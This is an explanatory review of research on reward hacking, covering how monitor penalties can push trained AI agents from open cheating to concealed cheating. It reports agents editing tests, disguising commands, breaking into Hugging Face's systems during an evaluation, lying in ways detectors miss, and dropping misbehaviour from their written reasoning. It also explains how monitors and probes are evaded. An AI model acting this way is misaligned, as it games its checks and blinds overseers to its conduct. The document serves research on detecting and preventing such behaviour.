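A policy can escape a penalty by behaving well, or by misbehaving in ways that the monitor misses. Which one training favours depends largely on how much reward each receives. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model of reward hacking to derive the conditions for each outcome. Hochberg treats a penalty as a form of natural selection. Training produces many variants of a behaviour, and those that escape the penalty become more common, much as a pesticide favours resistant insects.

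In this model, a penalty can restore honest work on tasks the agent is confident it can solve. On other tasks, it replaces open cheating with concealed cheating unless the monitor catches nearly all of the concealed cheating.

### Four actions and their payoffs

An agent works through a series of tasks, such as programming problems with automated tests, and some of them have no legitimate solution. On each task it can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that the task is unsolvable. Rewriting the tests is open cheating. Writing code that works only for those tests counts as concealed cheating if the monitor detects it less often than open cheating, whether or not the agent meant to hide anything.

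Completing a task earns a reward of 1, and so does successful cheating before any penalty. Honest work on a solvable task reduces the agent's net reward by $e$. On an unsolvable task, an honest agent gives up and has a net reward of 0. Cheating reduces net reward by $k$, and concealing it reduces net reward by a further $c$. The monitor detects open cheating with probability $d_O$ and concealed cheating with a lower probability, $d_K$.

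Suppose the penalty takes away the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating. Open cheating then earns $1-k$ if it escapes and $-k$ if it doesn't, so its average payoff is

$$u_O = (1-d_O)(1-k) + d_O(-k) = 1 - d_O - k$$

The same reasoning gives the payoff of concealed cheating:

$$u_K = 1 - d_K - c - k$$

In Hochberg's main example, the monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating, and the costs are $e=0.05$, $k=0.01$ and $c=0.02$. These values are illustrative and don't come from data. The table gives the average payoffs without a penalty, with one, and under two alternatives. In the last column, the developer gives a reward of 1 for a report that a task is unsolvable, but checks 20% of reports and gives no reward for those it finds to be false.

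| Action | No penalty | Penalty | No reward for any cheating | Penalty and paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Giving up, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Report, solvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Report, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

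Without a penalty, open cheating gets the highest reward on every task. Adding the penalty makes honest work the highest-reward option on solvable tasks and concealed cheating the highest-reward option on unsolvable ones.

### How good the monitor has to be

Subtracting one cheating payoff from the other gives $u_K - u_O = d_O - d_K - c$. Under the penalty, concealed cheating therefore beats open cheating whenever

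$$d_O - d_K > c$$

In the example, concealment lowers the chance of detection by 0.8 and costs only 0.02. On an unsolvable task, the alternative to cheating is to give up, for a payoff of zero. When concealment beats open cheating, the penalty ends cheating on such tasks only if $u_K$ is negative, which means

$$d_K > 1 - c - k$$

In the example, the monitor would have to catch more than 97% of concealed cheating to eliminate its payoff. If the monitor caught half, the payoff would still be 0.47.

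Adding monitors raises the combined detection rate, but slowly if each one is weak. If each independently caught 10% of concealed cheating, the developer would need 34 of them to catch more than 97%. If more than 3% of concealed cheating fell in a blind spot that all the monitors shared, no number of monitors would reach 97%. The safety judges that Lee and colleagues tested shared far more of their misses than that.

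A weak penalty can favour concealment on solvable tasks too. If training penalises only a tenth of the cheating that the monitor detects, open cheating earns 0.90, honest work 0.95 and concealed cheating 0.96. In the example, concealed cheating earns the most whenever training penalises between 2.5% and 20% of detections. Below that range open cheating earns the most, and above it honest work does.

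The payoffs determine which action eventually prevails, but the change takes time. Hochberg uses the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which an action spreads in proportion to its current frequency and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The formula for the spread of a trait under KL regularisation has the same form. In the example, open cheating starts out about 18 times as common as concealed cheating. On unsolvable tasks, concealed cheating overtakes it after 5 units of training time. If concealed cheating started a tenth as common, overtaking would take about 9 units.

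A developer who watched only the training monitor would see steady improvement, because the share of episodes it flags falls from 29% to 3%. But by the end, the agent cheats on all the unsolvable tasks, which make up 30% of the total.

### Tasks the agent doubts it can solve

An agent often can't tell in advance whether a task has a solution. Let $w$ be the probability it assigns to the task being unsolvable. Honest work then pays $(1-w)(1-e)$ on average, while concealed cheating pays $u_K$ whatever the value of $w$. Concealed cheating therefore pays more when

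$$w > 1 - \frac{u_K}{1-e} = 1 - \frac{0.87}{0.95} \approx 0.08$$

In the example, an 8% chance that the task is unsolvable is enough to make concealment the better choice. If honest work reduced the agent's payoff by more than 0.13 instead of 0.05, the threshold would be negative, and concealment would be the best choice even on tasks the agent knew it could solve.

An agent that judges solvability badly will therefore also cheat on tasks that it could have solved. Hochberg trained a small neural network on simulated tasks with a noisy cue about whether each was solvable. At one level of noise, the network ended up cheating and hiding it on 43% of the solvable tasks, close to the predicted 41%. When it had no cue and 30% of the tasks were unsolvable, it first became honest on nearly every task, but concealed cheating later spread to all of them.

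Unsolvable tasks occur in practice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. According to Hochberg, agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. This shows that concealment can already be among the behaviours on which a later penalty would act, though not that a penalty had taught the agents to conceal.

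### Larger fines

A developer could make the penalty for detected cheating larger than the reward for cheating. If each flagged episode also incurs a penalty $\varphi$, concealed cheating earns $0.87 - 0.1\varphi$, which is negative once $\varphi$ exceeds 8.7 times the reward.

False alarms raise the necessary fine, because an honest agent that gives up must sometimes pay it too. If the monitor flags honest episodes with probability $f$, giving up earns $-\varphi f$, so deterrence on unsolvable tasks requires

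$$\varphi > \frac{u_K}{d_K - f}$$

With a 5% false-alarm rate, the penalty has to exceed 17.4 times the reward. If the monitor flags honest behaviour as often as concealed cheating, no penalty is large enough. The developer also can't work out the right penalty from the monitor's flags, because it can't tell from them how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) model when large penalties deter AI agents from cheating, building on older economic research into how offenders avoid detection. A court can't usefully fine people more than they can pay, but a developer writes the agent's objective and can set the penalty as high as it likes. Even rare audits can then deter every type of agent, provided that the evidence survives concealment and the agent can't find out beforehand whether an audit is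 coming. If the agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from cheating, neither larger penalties nor more frequent audits deter every type.

Hochberg's model fixes the two detection rates, whereas Gans and Holden let the agent choose how thoroughly to conceal its violations. In their model, stronger auditing deters some agents but leads the rest to hide their violations better, so the chance of catching those agents can fall. Rare audits with severe sanctions are also the most vulnerable to agents that investigate the auditing system. This concern is realistic because the agents in the Hugging Face incident read the benchmark's paper and code to find out how it scored answers.

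The training algorithm may also weaken a penalty. In a GRPO group of eight rollouts on an unsolvable task, suppose seven give up and one cheats in a concealed way. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the cheat's advantage is +2.65 if the monitor misses it and −2.65 if the monitor catches it, whatever the size of the penalty. If the monitor catches 10% of such cheats, their average advantage is about +2.1, so training still favours cheating. In a variant of GRPO without this division, a larger penalty would lower the advantage of a caught cheat further.

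The coding experiments of Jiang and colleagues fit the idea that a monitor's quality matters less when the penalty is larger. With a weight of 1 on the monitor's score, their internal-state monitor reduced cheating to 0.0% of passing solutions late in training. A monitor that asked the model whether it had been truthful, fitted on the same labels, left cheating at 50.9%. With a weight of 10 and better training labels, both kinds of monitor held cheating below 1%. At that weight, a monitor score of 0.1 is enough to cancel a cheating solution's whole reward.

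### Removing the reward for all cheating

A developer can repair the flaw that makes cheating work instead of punishing detected cheating. For the coding agent, this could mean making the test files read-only, grading solutions with tests that the agent never sees, and removing tasks that have no solution. If the repair is complete, cheating gets no reward whether or not the monitor detects it. Concealment still reduces the reward by 0.03, so honest work or giving up gets a higher reward than concealed cheating at every level of belief.

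Attempts to cheat may persist for a long time because they are only slightly worse than giving up. With the example's values, open cheating on unsolvable tasks takes about 92 units of training time to halve relative to giving up, whereas under the penalty, concealed cheating overtook open cheating in 5 units. The remaining attempts earn no reward, but they could still do damage if the agent has access to real systems.

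The more serious problem is that developers can repair only the flaws they know about. If they rely on a monitor to find flaws, repair removes the reward only for the cheating the monitor detects, so repair, like a penalty, may favour hidden cheating. Hochberg therefore recommends also auditing training environments without waiting for a monitor to find a problem. Repair is harder for harmful text than for faulty tests, because a helpfulness score may reward a harmful answer for doing what the user asked, and the developer has to recognise the harm before removing that reward.

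### Paying for honest reports

Another option is to keep the penalty and give the agent a reward $r$ for correctly reporting that a task is unsolvable. This reward must exceed what the agent gets from concealed cheating. In the example that is 0.87, nearly as much as it gets for solving a task. With three independent monitors that each catch 10% of concealed cheating, the threshold falls to 0.70.

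A high reward $r$ for reporting that a task is unsolvable can lead the agent to report solvable tasks too, so the developer checks a share $\sigma$ of the reports. A false report then has an expected reward of $r(1-\sigma)$. If $r = 1$, the developer must check more than 5% of reports for honest work to earn more than a false report on a task that the agent knows it can solve. If the agent believes a task is unsolvable with probability $w$, a report has an expected reward of $r[1-\sigma(1-w)]$, and reporting replaces concealed cheating when that reward exceeds $u_K$.

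The table gives the beliefs at which each action pays best when $r$ is 1.

| Reports checked | Honest work | Concealed cheating | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.05 | never | above 0.05 |
| 14% | below 0.08 | never | above 0.08 |
| 20% | below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.35 | above 0.35 |
| 50% | below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.74 | above 0.74 |

Checking more reports can bring concealment back. An agent that isn't sure whether a task is solvable risks earning nothing if it reports the task and it turns out to be solvable, and frequent checks make concealed cheating the safer choice. At the ideal checking rate of about 14%, the agent stops concealing its cheating, but it still reports every task it thinks has more than an 8% chance of being unsolvable, including many it could have solved. The ideal rate also depends on $u_K$, which the developer can't learn from the training monitor alone.

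Even with suitable rewards, training may not reach the predicted result. Under the replicator equation, concealed cheating spreads first and reports slowly replace it. When Hochberg trained one small network on all the tasks, concealed cheating was still dominant on unsolvable tasks after 8,000 updates in 50 of 100 runs. With a separate network for each kind of task, this happened in 4 of 100 runs. With a single network and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each weight update, it happened in all 50 runs.

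Hochberg's tentative explanation is that training on solvable tasks suppresses reporting on all tasks. In the example, 70% of tasks are solvable, and on these a report earns 0.80 while honest work earns 0.95. The network learns to report less on solvable tasks, and because it uses the same weights for all tasks, it reports less on unsolvable ones too. Meanwhile, it learns to cheat on unsolvable tasks and conceal it. It then reports so rarely that it hardly ever receives the reward for reporting.

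Rewarding reports before introducing the penalty prevented this in 98 of 100 runs. Forcing the network to occasionally try each action did not work reliably. With a bonus for varied behaviour, reporting prevailed in all ten runs, but the bonus also sustained some concealed cheating, on 5–8% of unsolvable tasks and 14–21% of solvable ones.

These failures may matter less for language models that already report impossible tasks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested five models on coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not cheat in any of their 240 episodes and pointed out the contradictory test in all but two. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its episodes, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about written dilemmas. Across the three models that cheated, only 27% of the final messages in cheating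 episodes clearly explained the conflict to the user. Rewarding such reports in training could therefore quickly make them common in one model and fail to do so in another.

Gans and Holden also favour giving credit for stopping. They show that trying to cheat is never worse than stopping if stopping earns nothing, detection only forfeits the reward, and the attempt has no downside of its own. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

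The same reasoning applies to dangerous requests in chat. Suppose a harmful answer earns 0.9 if the classifier misses it and 0 if the classifier catches it, while a refusal earns 0.1. Refusing earns more on average only if the classifier catches more than about 89% of harmful answers. If a helpful refusal earns 0.5, that threshold falls to about 44%. Rewarding useful safe answers, as safe-completions training does, may therefore reduce both over-refusal and the incentive to give harmful answers that escape detection.

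### Checking with a second monitor

Because the training monitor flags fewer episodes whether the agent stops cheating or hides it, Hochberg proposes a comparison with a second monitor. The developer must not use the second monitor in training or to choose between versions of the model. If it detects concealed cheating with a higher probability $d'_K$ and otherwise has the same error rates, the difference between the shares of episodes that the two monitors flag is

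$$(d'_K - d_K)\,\kappa$$

$\kappa$ is the fraction of episodes in which the agent hides its cheating. In the example, the second monitor catches 60% of concealed cheating. After the penalty has taken full effect, the second monitor flags 18% of episodes and the training monitor flags 3%. If the penalty had removed the cheating, the expected difference between these two rates would be zero.

About 50 episodes are enough to detect this difference four times out of five. If only 1% of episodes contained concealed cheating, the test would need about 1,400. At the original rate of concealed cheating, but with a second monitor that caught 30% of it instead of 60%, the test would need about 175 or 190 episodes, depending on the calculation method.

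Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison when they used their internal-state monitor to find the cheating that their word-based detector no longer caught.

The test can fail to detect concealment if both monitors miss the same cases. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, and Hochberg cites earlier research in which models that had learned to evade one probe also evaded some probes not used in training. Agreement between monitors is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour unless they rely on different kinds of information. An agent could also behave well only when it recognises that it is being checked. Hochberg compares this with an experiment in which self-replicating computer programs evolved to recognise a test environment and stop replicating there.

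The two monitors can also disagree when no cheating has occurred. If the training monitor flags 1% of honest episodes and the second monitor flags 4%, their rates differ by three percentage points. A developer must therefore measure both error rates on cases with known answers before interpreting the difference. These errors can be large, and the human audit by Lee and colleagues found that their measuring models greatly overstated missed harm. Even if the difference does reflect concealed cheating, it doesn't show that the penalty caused it, because such cheating can also arise without a penalty.

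More specifically, the belief threshold implies that the monitors should differ mainly on tasks the agent is not confident it can solve. Nobody has yet tested this prediction on a language model.

### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that the same basic method can either remove misbehaviour or favour concealment. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company's finance chief asks the company's AI-powered app whether anything unusual has happened. The app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The app can answer truthfully by disclosing this or deceptively by denying that there was any incident.

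Cundy and Gleave trained the lie detector, a small classifier of the original model's internal states, on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. They simulated ordinary labellers who prefer lies they don't notice, and a careful labeller who reviews every answer the detector flags. An unnoticed lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1. The simulated labellers would choose an unnoticed lie over the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie about 5% of the time.

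They used these preferences to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model, with either GRPO or DPO. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model to predict the labels. When the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, the GRPO policies were mostly honest. When it caught fewer than about 70%, the policies lied in more than 85% of answers, and the detector used to help label the data missed nearly all of these lies. Lying was measured by a GPT-4o judge that agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

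With a detector that catches 70% of lies, an average lie earns 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points, while the truth earns 1 point. Lying could earn more than the truth only if the policy favoured lies that the detector would miss, so these policies must have learned to choose such lies. The average detection rate on fixed data is therefore a poor guide to $d_K$, the rate for the lies that training will select.

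An undetected lie gets a higher reward than the truth however accurate the detector is, so the rewards alone don't explain the honest policies. Cundy and Gleave suggest that when the detector is very accurate, the data contain too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn what they have in common. In support of this, a second, more capable reward model led to more lying at the same detector accuracy. But they doubt that the reward model's accuracy is the whole explanation, because the lying rate rose much more sharply than the reward model's ability to recognise undetected lies.

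The strength of KL regularisation towards a mostly honest reference model also affected lying. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, strong regularisation brought the lying rate close to zero, but with a KL coefficient below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At 0.001, the answers followed a fixed template that began with a note about responding with caution. In terms of Hochberg's model, regularisation adds a penalty for unusual forms of concealment. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the coefficient had much less effect.

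Models trained with DPO had lying rates below 25% at realistic detector accuracies. They learned from fixed pairs of answers instead of generating their own during training, so they had less opportunity to come across lies the detector missed. This supports the idea that exploration contributes to concealment, but DPO isn't a general solution because it can shift probability to unintended answers.

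Many of the evasive answers still had higher detector scores than truthful answers, but fell below the threshold the researchers had used in training. A lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using lie detectors in training only when the detection rate is high, regularisation is strong, exploration is limited and a separate monitor checks for evasion. Their evidence comes from one dataset, simulated labellers and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Lies may be easier to detect in larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn to evade a detector.

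### Stronger penalties in published coding runs

Hochberg also reanalysed published results from 266 runs in which other researchers had trained two language models to write code. The reward depended on passing a visible test, and the penalty came from a probe for deception. Additional tests, which did not affect the reward, measured whether the code worked. A much higher pass rate on the visible test than on all the tests suggests that a model learned to pass the visible test without solving the problem. The table also includes 29 runs without a penalty.

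| Weight of the penalty | Runs | Runs with a gap above 30 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 21 (72%) |
| 1 | 86 | 46 (53%) |
| 3 | 90 | 31 (34%) |
| 10 | 90 | 13 (14%) |

So large gaps were less common at higher penalties, which is evidence against the idea that penalties generally make hidden cheating worse. A gap can also come from ordinary programming errors, and it can shrink because fewer solutions pass the visible test. But it measures behaviour more directly than the probe's scores do.

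Low probe scores were a poor guide to good behaviour. In 119 of the 266 runs, the trained model's average score was at most 0.1, yet 75 of these runs had gaps above 10 percentage points. Hochberg then checked the same probe's scores on the frozen original model as it processed the trained model's answers. This check flagged 52 of the 119 runs, 42 of them with gaps above 10 points. Of the 67 runs that passed both checks, 33 still had gaps above 10 points, so the probe could miss bad code even when applied to a model that training had not changed.

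All 33 of those runs used weak KL regularisation, with a coefficient of 0.01 or less. None of the 27 runs that passed both checks with stronger regularisation had a gap above 10 points. This agrees with what Cundy and Gleave found. But the score limit of 0.1 was arbitrary, and it excluded many strongly regularised runs that behaved well.

These runs don't test Hochberg's conditions directly. The penalty applied from the start of training, whereas in Hochberg's model it begins after open cheating has spread. The published data also don't show which tasks the models estimated they could solve, how often the probe detected each kind of cheating, or how much concealment reduced the benefit of cheating.

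### Assumptions the experiments have not tested

Hochberg compares the model with nine earlier experiments and finds them broadly consistent with it. In one, OpenAI's reasoning model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent. In another, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a penalty on easily detected hacks prevented both the hacking and its spread to other misbehaviour. None of the experiments measured the detection rates and costs in the two conditions, so a broad match is easy to achieve.

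The belief threshold has even less support, and there is some indirect evidence against it. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measured cheating on coding tasks altered to make them impossible. Models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks, where they might be expected to be more confident of finding an honest solution. This doesn't refute the threshold, because models may also recognise more easily that a simple task is impossible. The benchmark also didn't measure the effect of a penalty in training.

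The model assumes that the effort of cheating and concealment lowers the policy's score on the training objective. In many runs the reward depends only on the result, so extra effort doesn't lower it. In those runs, even a slight advantage in avoiding detection favours concealment, and the monitor would have to catch all concealed cheating to make it no more rewarding than giving up.

Treating each level of belief as a separate policy is another simplification. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation similar to the replicator equation for reinforcement learning in language models, which supports Hochberg's general approach. But in that equation, the reward for one answer also changes the probability of others, including answers to different prompts. The failed reporting runs show that these effects can change the outcome.

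Concealment may also be too rare at the start to spread during a real run. In Hochberg's simulations with a single network and the simplest optimiser, concealed cheating took a median of 250 updates to dominate on unsolvable tasks when it began at 1% of actions, and 1,950 when it began at 0.3%. At 0.1% the median was 18,450, and in 7 of 20 runs it still did not dominate after 20,000 updates. With the Adam optimiser, concealed cheating took only about 2.8 times as long when it began at a tenth of the frequency. A penalty that looks successful in a short run could therefore fail in a longer one, or after a change of optimiser.

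## Effects of penalties on a model's written reasoning

Concealment is particularly harmful in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer, because developers read this text to learn what the model is trying to do. Penalising the reasoning may lead the model to stop writing about its misbehaviour but continue to misbehave. Penalising only the final answer can have a similar effect.

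### Why developers read the reasoning

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* why a model's written reasoning should be informative. Reinforcement learning favours reasoning that makes a high reward more likely. Because the model learned to write from human text, the most useful reasoning will probably be in ordinary language. The reasoning also influences what the model does next. If a programming agent writes that a task seems hard and that it could skip some of the tests, it becomes more likely to skip them than to write a proper solution.

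Baker and colleagues tested this at OpenAI while training what was then the company's most advanced model. The model acted as an agent and had to add features to a codebase so that all the tests passed. GPT-4o, which was much weaker at programming, checked its rollouts for cheating. The agent discovered two tricks that worked in nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. Simple text searches could find both tricks afterwards, so the researchers could check how many instances GPT-4o had caught.

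| What GPT-4o could see | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both tricks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, final outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

When GPT-4o saw only actions and outputs, 81% of the rollouts it flagged contained one of the two tricks. When it also saw the reasoning, 77% did, so the improvement did not come from flagging everything. Some of the rest probably contained other kinds of cheating, which GPT-4o was also checking for. It flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them.

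The reasoning is not a complete record, however. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic expresses little confidence that any leading model gives a full and accurate account of how it reasons. The report relies on a weaker claim, that a model has to write down its steps when a problem takes many steps that build on one another. If a topic never appears in the reasoning, the model can think about it only inside the network as it produces each token, which limits how elaborate that thinking can be. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, so it was not hiding useful information in its exact wording, at least in mathematics. Reading the reasoning should therefore work best for catching misbehaviour that takes planning, and less well for catching a simple choice such as doing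 a task slightly badly on purpose.

### Penalising the reasoning

Since the monitor was so accurate, Baker and colleagues tried using one to penalise a model during training. They trained a less advanced reasoning model in similar coding environments, where it could edit the tests and the testing software, although its prompt included an instruction not to. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the tests but failed once the researchers undid the model's changes to them. This measure misses other tricks, such as writing the expected results into the code, but the researchers found by inspection that editing the tests was the easiest trick for the model to learn. GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it saw only the reasoning, so that the experiment would isolate the penalty's effect on that text.

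In the ordinary run, the reward depended only on passing the tests. Cheating increased steadily, and by the middle of training the monitor caught almost all of it because the agent wrote openly about its plans. In the other run, a rollout earned its reward only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor.

The agent trained with the penalty wrote more honest solutions and cheated less overall than the one from the ordinary run. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical example, the agent discussed several possible fixes and some files it wanted to check in its reasoning, then rewrote a test so that it would always pass.

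Baker and colleagues also compared the penalty with a filter. They let each agent attempt a task up to 32 times, until the monitor accepted the reasoning. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more honest solutions than the ordinary agent with this filter, and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, the penalised agent's cheating began to rise quickly, while the filtered ordinary agent's cheating stayed low. Midway through training, however, the ordinary agent often used all 32 attempts without producing a solution that the monitor accepted.

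In principle, a developer could use the penalty while it helps and stop before the model starts concealing its misbehaviour. But Baker and colleagues could tell when concealment began only because they had built tasks on which a program could detect the cheating. Without such a check, the monitor would report a low rate of misbehaviour both before and after that point.

The concealed cheating was very simple. A monitor that also saw the agent's actions would have had a good chance of noticing an edited test. A more complicated trick might be hard to carry out without writing about it, but Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

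When a monitor finds no sign of a behaviour in a model's reasoning, the model may have left the information out or written it in a form the monitor can't read. If another monitor can predict the behaviour from the same text, the text must contain the information, but if no known monitor can, both explanations remain possible. Skaf and colleagues found in 2025 that models penalised for using particular words in their reasoning learned substitutes, including for words that training had not penalised.

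### When only the answer carries a penalty

An obvious precaution is to hide the reasoning from the classifier and penalise only the final answer. This doesn't fully protect the reasoning, because of an effect called feedback spillover. Let $z$ be the reasoning that a policy $\pi$ writes in response to a prompt $x$, $y$ the answer that follows, and $h(y)$ the penalty on the answer. For one rollout, the penalty adds this term to the policy-gradient update:

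$$-h(y)\left[\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

Penalising an answer also makes the reasoning $z$ that led to it less likely, through the gradient term $\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)$. Suppose a model can find the answer to a question in a hint, and the developer subtracts 1 point from answers that mention the hint. The answer mentions the hint 80% of the time when the reasoning does, and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Reasoning that mentions the hint then loses 0.8 points on average, while reasoning that leaves it out loses 0.2. Training therefore favours reasoning that leaves out the hint, even though no grader has read the reasoning.

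The term containing $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)$ directly changes only how likely the answer $y$ is, given the prompt $x$ and the reasoning $z$. But the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns not to mention something in its answers may also stop mentioning it in its reasoning.

Each route has its own remedy. Reward targeting removes the penalty from the update to the reasoning, so that only the task reward trains the reasoning. "Mind and face" uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so that changes to the second model's weights can't affect the first. Kim and Kumar likewise had to score reasoning and answers separately when they trained a model to produce unsafe reasoning and safe answers.

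Researchers tested the effect and both remedies in November 2025, using Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and averaging the results over ten runs. They penalised only text outside the reasoning, then ran the same check on the reasoning without using the result in training.

In the first setting, a model had to submit the answer to a puzzle by calling a Python script. The answer was random, so the only reliable way to get it was to read it in the script that checked it. The penalty applied when the model mentioned doing this. In another setting, the model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty for writing out the derivative in full. In the last setting, each question had a randomly chosen correct answer and came with a hint that gave the answer away, and the penalty applied when the model mentioned the hint.

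| Setting | Reasoning after training with the penalty | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Checking script | Mentioned reading the script less often, though the model nearly always submitted the right answer | Spillover eliminated, reward still high |
| Polynomials | Full derivative disappeared | Full derivative mostly returned, reward unchanged |
| Hints | Mentioned the hint much less often, though the model still used it | Mentions about as frequent as without a penalty, reward close to zero |

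The remedies therefore had a serious drawback in the hint setting. Each remedy used alone also kept the hints visible, but lowered the reward.

In the polynomial setting, the penalised behaviour was writing out the full derivative, and the model did stop writing it. This shows that a penalty on answers can greatly change how a model reasons, but it is not a case of concealment, as the researchers conceded when a reader questioned the result. The evidence of concealment comes from the settings with scripts and hints, where the model kept using information it no longer mentioned.

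Even there, the model could earn the task reward only by using the script or the hint, so it could avoid the penalty and still earn the reward only by not mentioning it. A harm penalty, by contrast, usually leaves the model the option of a harmless answer. The experiments are therefore good evidence that both routes exist, but we can't infer from them how strongly an ordinary harm penalty would affect the reasoning of a much larger model.

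KL regularisation may put a similar indirect pressure on the reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about flaws in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these. The models learned to exploit them anyway during reinforcement learning. A model trained with a KL penalty wrote reasoning that did not match its cheating, while the reasoning of a model trained without one did match. This is possibly because the KL penalty discourages text that the original model would seldom have written, such as a plan to cheat. The penalty also discourages cheating, but the reward for cheating can outweigh it. The comparison involved only two runs, and it points in the opposite direction from Cundy and Gleave's finding that strong regularisation reduced undetected lying.

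### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

Even developers who want to keep the reasoning out of the reward have failed. In the April 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic didn't know how much the error had changed the reasoning of the final Mythos Preview model, but thought it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

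This was at least the second such accident at the company, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood suspects that many groups were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all for this mistake. It argues that someone who read the exact input to the reward function in 100 random episodes would probably have found the larger error. A sample of that size would almost certainly include an exposed episode at the larger error's rate of 8%, but would have only about a 1% chance of including one at a rate of 0.01%. An automated check could cover far more episodes by changing only the reasoning in a rollout and testing whether the reward changes.

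Anthropic later found more sources of exposure, after believing several times that it had removed almost all of them. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi quotes the company's revised estimates from August: 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, and less than 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. By thezvi's account, the company now thinks that the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful to monitors, based on evidence from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret task without being noticed. However, Anthropic did not see signs that the reasoning had become less faithful.

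OpenAI found the same kind of mistake in May 2026, when it built a system to detect whether graders could see a model's reasoning and scanned its earlier training runs. Language models that graded rollouts had been able to read the reasoning for part of the training of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of rollouts. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account.

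OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done much harm, for two main reasons. Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders that couldn't. A score for how well monitors can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but didn't repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

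Redwood mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. It also described how both measurements could look normal despite real damage. Suppose the policy mentions a misaligned goal, such as seeking power, in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this would be about 15 rollouts in every million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The average reward would hardly change, but the policy could learn never to mention such goals. The rest of its reasoning would stay as readable as before, so the monitorability score wouldn't change either. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training taught the models to leave out something this concerning.

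The disagreement is largely about scale. OpenAI's measurements can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in 1% of cases, because two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree more often than that even if neither saw the reasoning. Redwood guesses that the whole run contained ten trillion tokens. If so, 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens, which could be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such pressure changes the reasoning.

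OpenAI ran its own experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. None of the amounts of training it tried changed the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood found this compelling for those properties, but noted that rare remarks about misaligned goals might take more or less training to remove than a confident tone. Repeating the experiment with such remarks as the target would be more informative.

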